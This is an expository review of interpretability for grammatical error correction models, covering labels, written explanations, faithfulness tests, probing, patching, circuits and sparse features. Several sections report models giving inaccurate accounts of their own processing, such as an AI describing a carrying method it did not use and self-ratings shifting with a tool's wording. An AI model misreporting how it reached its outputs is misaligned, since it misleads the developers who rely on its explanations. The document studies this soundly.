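Koh and colleagues distinguish the strict bottleneck from two looser designs. The first, which corresponds to MoECE, predicts the concepts and the output side by side, so editing a concept doesn't change the output. The second, which corresponds to Seq2Edits, predicts the output from both the input and the predicted concepts. Editing a concept can therefore change the output, but the model may still get the concept's old value from the input.

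| Design | Effect of changing the label by hand | What the label supports | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information (Seq2Edits) | The word may change | The label was available when the network chose the word, and may have influenced it | None found; labels usually raised the score |
| Shared routing (MoECE) | None | Tokens of this type tend to go to particular experts | None found; a possible gain with one router |
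| Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | The output is recomputed from the new value | The output followed from these concept values | None on x-rays, 6.5 points on birds, more when important concepts are missing |

The losses in performance aren't directly comparable, because those for the strict bottleneck were measured on images. But the pattern makes sense, since only the strict bottleneck takes information away from the part of the network that produces the output. On the bird photographs, the side-by-side design had the lowest error rate, 16.2%, although its concepts had no effect on its answers.

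A strict bottleneck for correction couldn't use ERRANT's labels alone, because a label like VERB:SVA (subject-verb agreement) doesn't specify the replacement word. GECToR's operation labels come closer to working, since the label and the source word together determine the edit. An engineer can be certain how the label turned "dream" into "dreams", but not why the network predicted that label.

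## Explanations written in sentences and whether they are faithful

A learner who sees the label VERB:SVA has to look up the rule herself. A sentence can give her the rule and show where it applies: "'Dream' should be 'dreams' because its subject, 'he', is third-person singular." The word "because" also makes the sentence sound more like an account of how the program found the correction. Whether the sentence is such an account depends on which model wrote it and what information that model had.

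### From labels to sentences

One early step was to mark the words that justify a correction. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (Fei, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents EXPECT, a collection of 21,017 corrections. Annotators gave each correction one of 15 error types and, where they could, marked "evidence words" in the sentence. When "I enjoy study accounting" becomes "I enjoy studying accounting", the evidence word is "enjoy". Without that mark, a beginner might think that "studying" has to match the ending of "accounting". In the running example, the evidence for "dreams" would be "he".

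Fei and colleagues then trained a network to explain corrections. It reads the faulty sentence and the corrected one, marks the evidence words and picks the error type. It scored an F0.5 of 69.0 on test sentences, while three researchers who did the same task averaged 77.2. It chose the annotators' error type 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the researchers.

Those corrections came from teachers. When two programs made the corrections instead, the score fell to 57.4 for T5, which rewrites whole sentences, and to 60.1 for GECToR, which applies operation labels.

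*GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* moved on to full sentences. Its researchers first gave GPT-4 a worked example and 30 pairs of faulty and corrected German sentences. GPT-4 covered only 60.2% of the edits and described some changes that nobody had made. When the researchers added a list of the edits, coverage rose to 82.4%, so they split the work into two steps:

1. A version of GPT-3.5, trained on 500 annotated sentence pairs, lists the edits as insertions, deletions, replacements or relocations.
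2. GPT-4 reads both sentences and the list, then writes a sentence for each edit in the form "The word X is replaced by Y because …", followed by an error type.

The first step found 92.3% of the edits in a German test. Two German teachers then checked 1,986 of the finished explanations and judged 93.9% fully correct. In 65 explanations the description of the edit was wrong, and in 29 the reason was wrong. GPT-4 also left at least 67 errors unexplained. For Chinese, where GPT-4 did both steps, one teacher judged 98.0% of 302 explanations correct.

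An explanation can be correct and still leave out what the learner needs. When "mit 2 Zimmer" ("with 2 rooms") was corrected to "mit 2 Zimmern", GPT-4 wrote that the noun should be in the dative case, but not that the preposition "mit" requires the dative. The high scores depend on the difficulty of the errors. In *RE²*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain errors from school examinations taken by native speakers of Chinese. Only 71% of its explanations were accurate, although the prompt included both the edits and the error type.

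In *EXCGEC*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2024) present a collection of 8,216 Chinese sentences in which each edit has an error type, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written description. GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the faulty sentence, the correction and a list of edits, and native speakers removed the bad ones. The guidelines require each description to be faithful, which Ye and colleagues define as "targeted to a specific edit". By this definition, a description of subject-verb agreement would be faithful if attached to "dream" → "dreams" and unfaithful if attached to the comma. This requirement is useful, but it concerns relevance, so a description could meet it and still be entirely wrong about how the model found the correction.

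Written descriptions are hard to score automatically. Ye and colleagues counted the words and phrases that each description shared with a reference, and found that the resulting scores for six models were similar to the ratings of two human judges. But a count that works for averages can miss a serious error in a single explanation, because "the noun must be dative" and "the noun must be accusative" differ by only one word.

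*ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem for Arabic by using explanations written in advance. Its scheme has 28 error types, which branch into 177 types of correction and 374 types of explanation, each with a fixed text for learners. One edit can need several texts. In the paper's example, the word for "their friends" in "their friends came" contains two spelling errors, and the second needs three texts. One explains the spelling by the vowel that goes with the letter, another explains the vowel by the nominative case, and a third explains the case by the word's role as subject. The two annotators, who had designed the scheme, chose exactly the same explanations for 78.7% of 1,000 word pairs. A program can score such choices because each text is in effect a long, detailed label.

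### Explanations by a second model

In EXPECT and GEE, the explainer sees only the source sentence X, the correction Y and the edits between them. The earlier calculation about ERRANT's labels therefore applies here too, with a small change. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same two sentences can produce different explanations. But that randomness doesn't depend on M, the internals of the corrector. For an explanation S by a separate model:

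I(S; M | X, Y) = H(S | X, Y) − H(S | X, Y, M) = 0

The two uncertainties are no longer zero, but they are equal, so a reader who has both sentences learns nothing further about the corrector from the explanation. The second model might still produce a possibly correct guess, such as that correctors often rely on common phrases, but that guess would come from general knowledge, and a well-informed reader could make it too.

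An explanation by a second model can still affect a correction. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a small model reads the uncorrected sentence and guesses in writing what is wrong with it. A search program uses that guess to find corrected sentences with similar errors, which the corrector receives as examples. The corrector never reads the guess itself. The guess doesn't describe anything the corrector did, and the small model writes one even when the sentence contains no error.

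### Explanations by the model that made the edit

When one model does both jobs, it can write the explanation before or after the correction. Ye and colleagues trained versions of Qwen1.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to do each, and compared them with a pair of separate models:

| Design | F0.5 of the corrections | Correct error types |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then explain | 26.5 | 62.0% |
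| Explain, then correct | 13.7 | 23.4% |
| One model corrects, another explains | 30.3 | 65.8% |

Only an explanation written before the correction can influence it, as a label can in Seq2Edits. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, writing the explanation first made the corrections worse, because explaining an error without having the correction is hard and a bad explanation misled the model. When they supplied the reference explanations instead, F0.5 rose from 13.7 to 66.4. This oracle experiment shows that the model uses the explanation, but reference explanations quote the corrected words, so the model could often copy the answer.

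An explanation written afterwards might still be accurate. If the model explains its correction in the same conversation, its later layers can still use attention to access the values it computed while reading and correcting the sentence. Information about how it arrived at "dreams" could reach the explanation that way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about that process to draw on.

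Training on EXCGEC gives no reason to expect faithful explanations. Qwen learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4 had written from pairs of sentences, just as Seq2Edits learned to imitate ERRANT's labels. Neither training target depended on how the network made its corrections. Finding out whether a self-explanation is faithful requires testing the model's behaviour.

### Adding a word to the running example

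*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, the word influenced it, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the word; otherwise, the explanation should leave it out.

Suppose a language model corrects "he still dream to become a super hero" to "he still dreams of becoming a super hero", and explains that "he" is singular. A tester then adds "often", making the source "he still often dream to become a super hero". The subject hasn't changed, so the verb still needs its "-s". But the new word breaks up the phrase "still dream", which could change the correction if the model was relying on that phrase.

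| What the model now does with "dream" | Does its new explanation mention "often"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes it to "dreams" | No | Pass |
| Changes it to "dreams" | Yes | Fail: the explanation cites a word that made no difference |
| Leaves it alone | Yes | Pass |
| Leaves it alone | No | Fail: the explanation omits a word that made the difference |

If the model leaves "dream" alone, its first explanation also becomes doubtful, because a model that relied only on "he" would have changed the verb both times.

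One insertion proves little, so Cheah and colleagues use thousands and calculate the correlation between influence and mention. Let a be the number of influential words that the explanations mention and b the number they omit, and let c and d be the same counts for words without influence:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose 50 inserted words change the answer and 50 don't, and the explanations mention 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then φ is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.41, where 1 is a perfect score. Mentioning every inserted word or none of them doesn't improve a model's score.

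The test checks only whether the explanation names the right word, not whether its claim about that word is true. The explanation "The adverb 'often' calls for the plain form of the verb" would pass in the third row, even though it is wrong about grammar and may be wrong about the model.

### Checking an explanation against the model's own behaviour

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ran a related test. They asked models to classify a text and name the most important word, then blanked out that word and asked again. If the word mattered most, the answer should change. It changed only 12–25% of the time for two versions of the model Tulu 2 on three classification tasks.

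Some of those failures may occur even when the explanation is faithful, because a text can contain several words that each support the same answer. Blanking out "he" in the running example would have a similar problem, since the model could reasonably predict that the missing subject was singular. Replacing "he" with "they" is a better test. If the explanation cited "he" as the reason but the model still writes "dreams" after "they", the explanation fails the test.

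Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and how much it contributed to the model's explanation, then checked whether the two rankings agreed. They tested over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two Llama models. With one model, question set and method of estimation, the rank correlation averaged 0.18. It averaged 0.32 for the best of five explanations of the same answer and 0.05 for the worst. Explanations of correct answers were not consistently better aligned than explanations of wrong ones.

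This measure does not account for the explanation's content. A model would score well if it relied heavily on "he" both when writing "dreams" and when writing the false explanation "'he' is a plural subject".

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to all tests that alter the input. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. They can also react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, or answer from general knowledge after the tester removes the important words. The tester can address the first problem by repeating each run. The second is less serious than it seems, because if removing a comma really changes the model's answer, the comma was one of the causes of that answer, and an explanation that mentions only grammar is incomplete. But a tester who wants to know whether "often" in particular mattered should also try other words in the same place.

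### Predicting what the model will do next

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about records such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted, both with and without the explanation, how it would answer for a second record that differed in at most two features.

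The records came from real data, which avoids the unnatural sentences that insertions can create. There were 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain would be 9/30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The observers' accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

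A sensible explanation might help regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

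The difference was consistent, but outsiders' explanations still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't require access to the model's own process. The remaining tenth could also come from knowledge of the model's general habits. A model that tends to give age a lot of weight may also tend to mention age, even if its explanation doesn't draw on the computation behind the particular answer.

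The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction between about 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The normalised gain on moral dilemmas like this was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

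Grammar would be a harder subject for this test. Suppose a corrector explains that it wrote "dreams" in one sentence because the subject was singular, and an observer has to predict whether it will change "Many people still dream of becoming rich". She will predict that it leaves this sentence alone, but anyone who knows English would predict that without the explanation. A faithful explanation would help her most where the corrector departs from the rules. If the corrector explained instead that it wrote "dreams" because "still dreams of" is a common phrase, she would know that it might wrongly change "dream" to "dreams" here too.

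### Reports that change with the wording of a tool

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) reached a less favourable result with a different kind of self-report. Four models (Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason. At each step, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. It could also use a second tool, which was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

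Although none of the 200 runs succeeded, a model's discomfort rating fell by an average of 1.17 points after it used the reset tool. The average fall ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. In one case, Claude went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". The models chose when to use the tool, so some ratings might have fallen anyway. But a neutral tool for checking the system's status produced smaller falls in all four models, and almost none in GPT-5.1 and Claude.

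The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. In two of the models, the effect persisted even when the instructions said that such language was cosmetic and that ratings should reflect only progress on the task.

The state of the task stayed fixed in this experiment, but the models' internal values changed, because every description and message becomes part of the text they process. Szeider acknowledges that the ratings may have been unfaithful, or may have faithfully tracked an internal state that wording can alter. In both cases they were poor evidence of how the work was going.

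The two 2026 results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues tested the reasons models gave for answers, while Szeider tested ratings of a supposed inner state. An explanation of an edit is closer to what Mayne and colleagues tested. Szeider's result is still a reason for caution when asking a corrector how confident it was, since the answer may depend on how the surrounding text describes the task.

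### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model to give faithful explanations requires examples of them, which have to come from the model's own behaviour. Nobody can write them in advance because, as Cheah and colleagues point out, a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's, and its effect can disappear as training changes the model.

Doi and colleagues obtained them by blanking out each word in turn and measuring how much less probable the model's answer became:

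influence of a word = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text without the word)

The researchers then trained the model to name the word with the greatest influence. When the larger Tulu 2 model judged sentiment, the share of named words that passed the blanking test rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. In another version, the model learned to change one word of the text so that its own answer would flip, and its success rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others. But when the smaller model named the key word in news stories, its score fell from 24.8% to 19.9% after training.

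Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had influenced the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The correlation φ rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 in two models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also used ordinary training to teach the models to answer the question "Did this word change your answer?" The models learned to answer it fairly well, but their explanations still didn't mention the words. A model can thus have information about its own behaviour that doesn't appear in its explanations.

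Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. Cheah and colleagues decided which words were influential by testing the model before reinforcement learning, and didn't update those decisions during training. The model's answers may have drifted towards the old decisions, which would raise the score without making the explanations more faithful. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, perhaps because a short text is less likely to mention a word by mistake.

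A model may also learn to pass one test of faithfulness without its explanations becoming more faithful in general. Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer explanations that drew on the same words as their answers. This improved the match between explanations and answers on new question sets without making the answers less accurate. But the improvement didn't carry over when the words' influence was estimated with a different method from the one used in training.

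A corrector could be trained in a similar way. It would earn a reward for citing "he" only if replacing "he" with "they" changes its choice of verb. Unlike ERRANT's labels, this training target would depend on the corrector's own behavior.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to look beyond faithfulness and ask whether an explanation helps someone make a decision or take a suitable action. They call this actionability. A medical model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. She would assess its sentences as arguments, and could find them useful even if they didn't describe how the model works.

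However, they propose actionability in addition to faithfulness, not as a replacement, arguing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strict for a student who only wants to learn the rule. It also fits poorly with their own example of the doctor, who can check the medical evidence herself.

Explanations should be required to be faithful when people's actions depend on how the model works. Suppose a developer reads a hundred explanations that cite the verb's subject and decides that the corrector needs no more training on subject-verb agreement. If those explanations are unfaithful, she may have stopped training too early.

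## What study of the network's internals can show

A developer who doubts a corrector's explanations can examine the network itself. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the internal parts and steps that produce an output, then test their findings by changing those parts while the network runs. A mechanistic account of "dream" → "dreams" would give her much that the label VERB:SVA leaves out:

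| Question | What the account would contain | What VERB:SVA tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the network represent the number of "he"? | The values, in a particular layer, that differ between "he" and "they" | The edit concerns agreement |
| How does that information reach the verb? | The attention heads that carry it from "he" to "dream" | Nothing |
| Which intervention removes or reverses the edit? | A change to those values that makes the network leave "dream" alone, although the sentence still contains "he" | Nothing |

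In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe the minimum a language model must do to handle subject-verb agreement. It has to store the subject's number, carry it to the place where the verb will go, and favour the matching verb form.

Most research on grammatical agreement inside networks concerns next-word prediction, so it covers only part of a corrector's task. After "he still", a language model only has to give "dreams" a higher probability than "dream". A corrector has "dream" in its input and usually copies source words, so it also has to detect that "dream" conflicts with "he" and override the copying.

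### Probing for agreement errors

Probing tests whether a network's internal values contain a given piece of information. It takes three steps:

1. Run sentences through the network and record the vector for each word at one layer.
2. Leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the word from its vector.
3. Test the probe on new sentences.

Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained probes to find subject-verb agreement errors, using ERRANT's label for them. They trained one set of probes on 1,936 sentences of learners' writing and another on 1,936 sentences from Wikipedia edits. They tested the probes on constructed pairs of sentences, such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" and the same sentence with "smile". The table gives the best layer's score for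 each of four models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with precision and recall weighted equally.

| Model | Probe trained on learners' writing | Probe trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Marking every verb as wrong | 0.43 | 0.43 |

ELECTRA's high score makes sense, because its original training task was to spot words that another model had substituted. In BERT, probes on the first five layers did little better than marking every verb, while those on layers 8 to 12 did much better. Davis and colleagues suggest that information about the noun's number reaches the verb between these two groups of layers.

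A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. For example, the vector for "dream" might reveal that the subject is singular even if the network writes "dreams" only because "still dreams of" is a common phrase. The lower scores after training on Wikipedia suggest that probes partly learn cues specific to their training sentences.

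A failed probe can also mislead. Probes of GPT-2 barely beat the baseline, yet *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) traces how the model gets from a subject to the correct verb form. GPT-2 may need the subject's number mainly when it predicts the verb, and retain little information about a mismatch afterwards.

The part of Seq2Edits that predicts the label resembles a probe, except that later layers receive its prediction. Like an accurate probe, an accurate label therefore shows at least that the network contains information about the type of edit.

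Newer work has extended probing to whole sentences. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) found that a very simple classifier could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models. Other properties of the sentences couldn't fully explain the separation.

### Error representations in language models

In *Encode Errors*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the vectors at one middle layer while two open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, corrected sentences. They then subtracted the vectors at unedited positions from those at edited positions and looked for the directions in which these differences varied most.

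The main direction separated errors from correct words, identifying over 98% of the correct words and over 65% of the errors. Adding a second direction grouped some errors by type. Sentences with the same tense error were close together whether they were about sport or art, whereas ordinary sentence representations grouped them by topic.

Peng and colleagues used these representations to find corrected examples with similar errors, then put those examples in the prompt for a second attempt. On one English test, choosing examples by similar meaning gave Llama an F0.5 of 48.2. Choosing them by error representation raised it to 53.8, or 57.6 when the prompt for the first attempt also included random examples. Much of the gain came from making fewer unnecessary changes.

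So the models' internal values contain useful information about errors before any label is attached. But the experiment doesn't show that the models use that information when they correct a sentence, because Peng and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the internal values. They suspect that specific components in the chosen layer process grammatical errors, but leave the search for them to future work.

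### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an internal value affects the output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In the running example, she could give a corrector "he still dream" and "they still dream", then copy the output of one attention head from the "they" run into the "he" run. If the corrector now leaves "dream" unchanged, that head carries information that the edit depends on.

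Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, did this with pronouns in 29 languages. Their prompts named a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to supply the verb form. They measured each head's effect as follows, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the model's score for the ending that suits the clean prompt, minus its score for the competing ending. Suppose D is 4 on the clean prompt, which contains "he", and −3 on the corrupted prompt, which contains "I". If copying one head's output from the clean run raises D from −3 to 0.5, it recovers 3.5 of the 7-point gap, or 50%.

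A given model tended to use the same heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. English resembled these languages most in the third-person singular, where its verbs take "-s". Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model gave the correct form, so their results don't explain agreement mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on how the two inputs differ. "He" and "I" differ in person, while "he" and "they" differ in number. *Beyond Patching* (2026) isolates number by using pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". The first should be followed by a singular verb and the second by a plural one. The nearby plural "ministers" is the same in both, so it can't account for any difference.

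A patch that has no effect may be in the wrong place. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that an effective patch has to be at the subject in early layers and at the last word before the prediction in later layers. A network may also carry the same information along two routes, so that blocking one leaves the output unchanged.

Patching each component separately takes one run per component, which is slow in a large network. Researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects at once by treating the network as approximately linear. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses this method to study grammar across languages. The estimates can be wrong. *RelP* (2025) offers a variant that matches real patching more closely, but important findings still need checking with real interventions.

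### A circuit for agreement

A circuit is a set of internal parts that together carry out a task. Yao and colleagues looked for one in pythia-1b, a small open language model, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number (singular or plural), the head carries it to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there influence the verb form.

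They tested the circuit with a quantity called the agreement gap, which is the average logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the other verb's. With the circuit intact, the gap was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Yao and colleagues then made two interventions:

- They replaced the circuit's values with averages, which removed most of the information about number. The gap fell to 0.76. They call the circuit 78% necessary, since (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78.
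- They replaced the values with those from the sentence with the opposite number. The gap fell to −2.29, so the model now favoured the wrong verb by about ten to one. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, which makes the circuit 83% sufficient: (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83.

The second intervention reversed the model's choice of verb without changing a word of the sentence, which is the kind of evidence that the label VERB:SVA does not provide.

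The circuit also differs from the textbook rule. Its ten subject neurons were highly active for plural nouns, but about as active for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns. The model seems to detect plurals and otherwise treat the subject as singular. If a corrector worked this way, it might write "dreams" because it had found no plural subject, though the label VERB:SVA would still describe the grammar correctly.

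Yao and colleagues also followed the mechanism through training. Early on, two heads in the last layer carried most of the information about grammatical number. Later in training, a head two layers before them took over this role. The model's accuracy on agreement stayed high, at 99.0% early in training and 94.8% at the end. A label on the output would have been the same before and after the change in mechanism.

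The circuit worked on other sentence structures and on examples from Wikipedia, but it failed on sentence patterns with an added adverb. This failure matters for the running example, where the adverb "still" separates "he" from the verb. Yao and colleagues picked some candidate neurons by hand and acknowledge that building the circuit involved judgement calls. They don't claim to have found the model's complete mechanism for agreement, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

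### Sparse features and their names

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a vector x from the original network into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs x from that list:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here f sets small values to zero, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each entry in z is called a feature. To find a sparse-feature circuit for "dreams", a researcher would:

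1. Train the autoencoder on vectors from many texts.
2. Name each feature by examining the texts in which it is most active. One might respond to plural subjects, for example.
3. Estimate how much each feature raises the score of "dreams" relative to "dream".
4. Keep the features with the largest effects, then change them and see whether the output follows.

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), circuits with fewer than 100 features can explain a large share of a model's behaviour on agreement tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as probes whose labels are unknown, and warns that the list may be incomplete.

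Feature names can mislead in the same way as edit labels. A feature that is active on plural subjects may not affect the verb. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe where a feature is active from labels that describe what it causes.

The same problem arises with neurons. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a network that handle misspelled input, the closest counterpart to the label SPELL. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, then added stray characters to the definitions. They used the name "typo neurons" for the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to these errors.

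Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model reduced its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. But its accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, whereas switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it by only two points. The typo neurons evidently have other functions too, so their name describes how the researchers found them better than what they do.

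### No mechanistic study of labelled edits

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a mechanistic study of a model that outputs labelled edits. When Qorib and colleagues reviewed interpretable error correction in 2024, they listed systems that show users error types, similar examples or evidence words. They also found that error types go to particular experts, but this is not a full mechanistic account. Davis and colleagues left the study of networks trained to detect errors for later work.

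Yao and colleagues traced routes through a network by changing a neuron and measuring the effect on the output, then repeating the change while holding one attention head fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. A similar experiment on Seq2Edits could be useful, with the label held fixed instead of the head.

A tester would give Seq2Edits "he still dream" and then "they still dream", forcing the label VERB:SVA and the same end position each time. If "dreams" were equally probable after both subjects, the subject's number would affect the word only through the label and the position. If "dreams" became less probable after "they", information about the subject would also be reaching the word through the bypass. The tester could then use patching to find where the bypass carries it. She would have to interpret the result carefully, because "they still dream" doesn't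 need an agreement edit and the forced label would be unusual there.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known comparison between a model's explanation and its internals involves arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the network, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features influenced one another as the model answered a prompt. They treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses and tested some of them by changing features in the original model.

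When the model added 36 and 59, they found two main paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these gave 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the tracing had shown no sign of it. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation that included the question about the model's method, and found the same features active.

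The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 with 9 to get the last digit, but it was wrong about the rest of the method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments that improved its predictions, which could produce any method that worked.

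The researchers had further evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. The same features were active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding a volume number that ends in 6 gives a year that ends in 5. When they replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

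Seq2Edits also learned its labels by imitation, so they could misdescribe how the network makes its corrections for a similar reason. The addition case shows that an explanation can fail to match the computation behind it, but not how often this happens.

Tracing can also support a model's account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When the model had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps included a calculation of which the researchers found no trace.

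### How much tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. A correction program may make several edits in every sentence, so nobody could check them all this way.

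The interpretable copy is also only an approximation. The researchers correct its errors with "error nodes", which they can't interpret. An effect in the copy may not exist in the original network, so they consider changes to the original model's output the most important check. Not finding a carry step in the addition case is weaker evidence than finding the two paths, since the part they couldn't interpret could contain such a step.

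Lindsey and colleagues took the model's attention patterns as given and didn't explain how the model computed them, which would be a particular problem for grammar. In the running example, a diagram might show that information about "he" reaches "dream", but not why the network connected those two words rather than, say, "years" and "dream".

People also decide how to describe the results. Lindsey and colleagues named features and grouped related ones by hand, and they call their simplified diagrams subjective. If a researcher called a group of features "subject-verb agreement", she would be choosing a label much as the designers of ERRANT did. Unlike them, she can change the group and see whether the verb changes, although this tests the group's effect more directly than it tests the label.

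### Detecting an error without being able to fix it

Finding information inside a network doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it to correct the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed attention. Qwen 2.5, a general language model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). But a probe on its internal values scored 98.2% AUROC, meaning it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

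The researchers then changed internal values in Qwen and Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' concept-based model, to make them detect the hazards they had missed. The table shows how many misses each method corrected and how many correct detections it spoiled.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: set hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
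| Steerling: set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: fix 20 hazard-related sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push values in a chosen direction, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The most successful method left 76% of the misses uncorrected. In Steerling, changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The sparse features also failed, but this result is less conclusive because Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases. They suggest that later layers may have compensated for the change.

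Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside Qwen and the information in its answers, but that figure is doubtful because it subtracts a detection rate from a ranking score, and these measure different things. The program that scored Qwen's answers also missed some warnings because of their wording. A better version of the program raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

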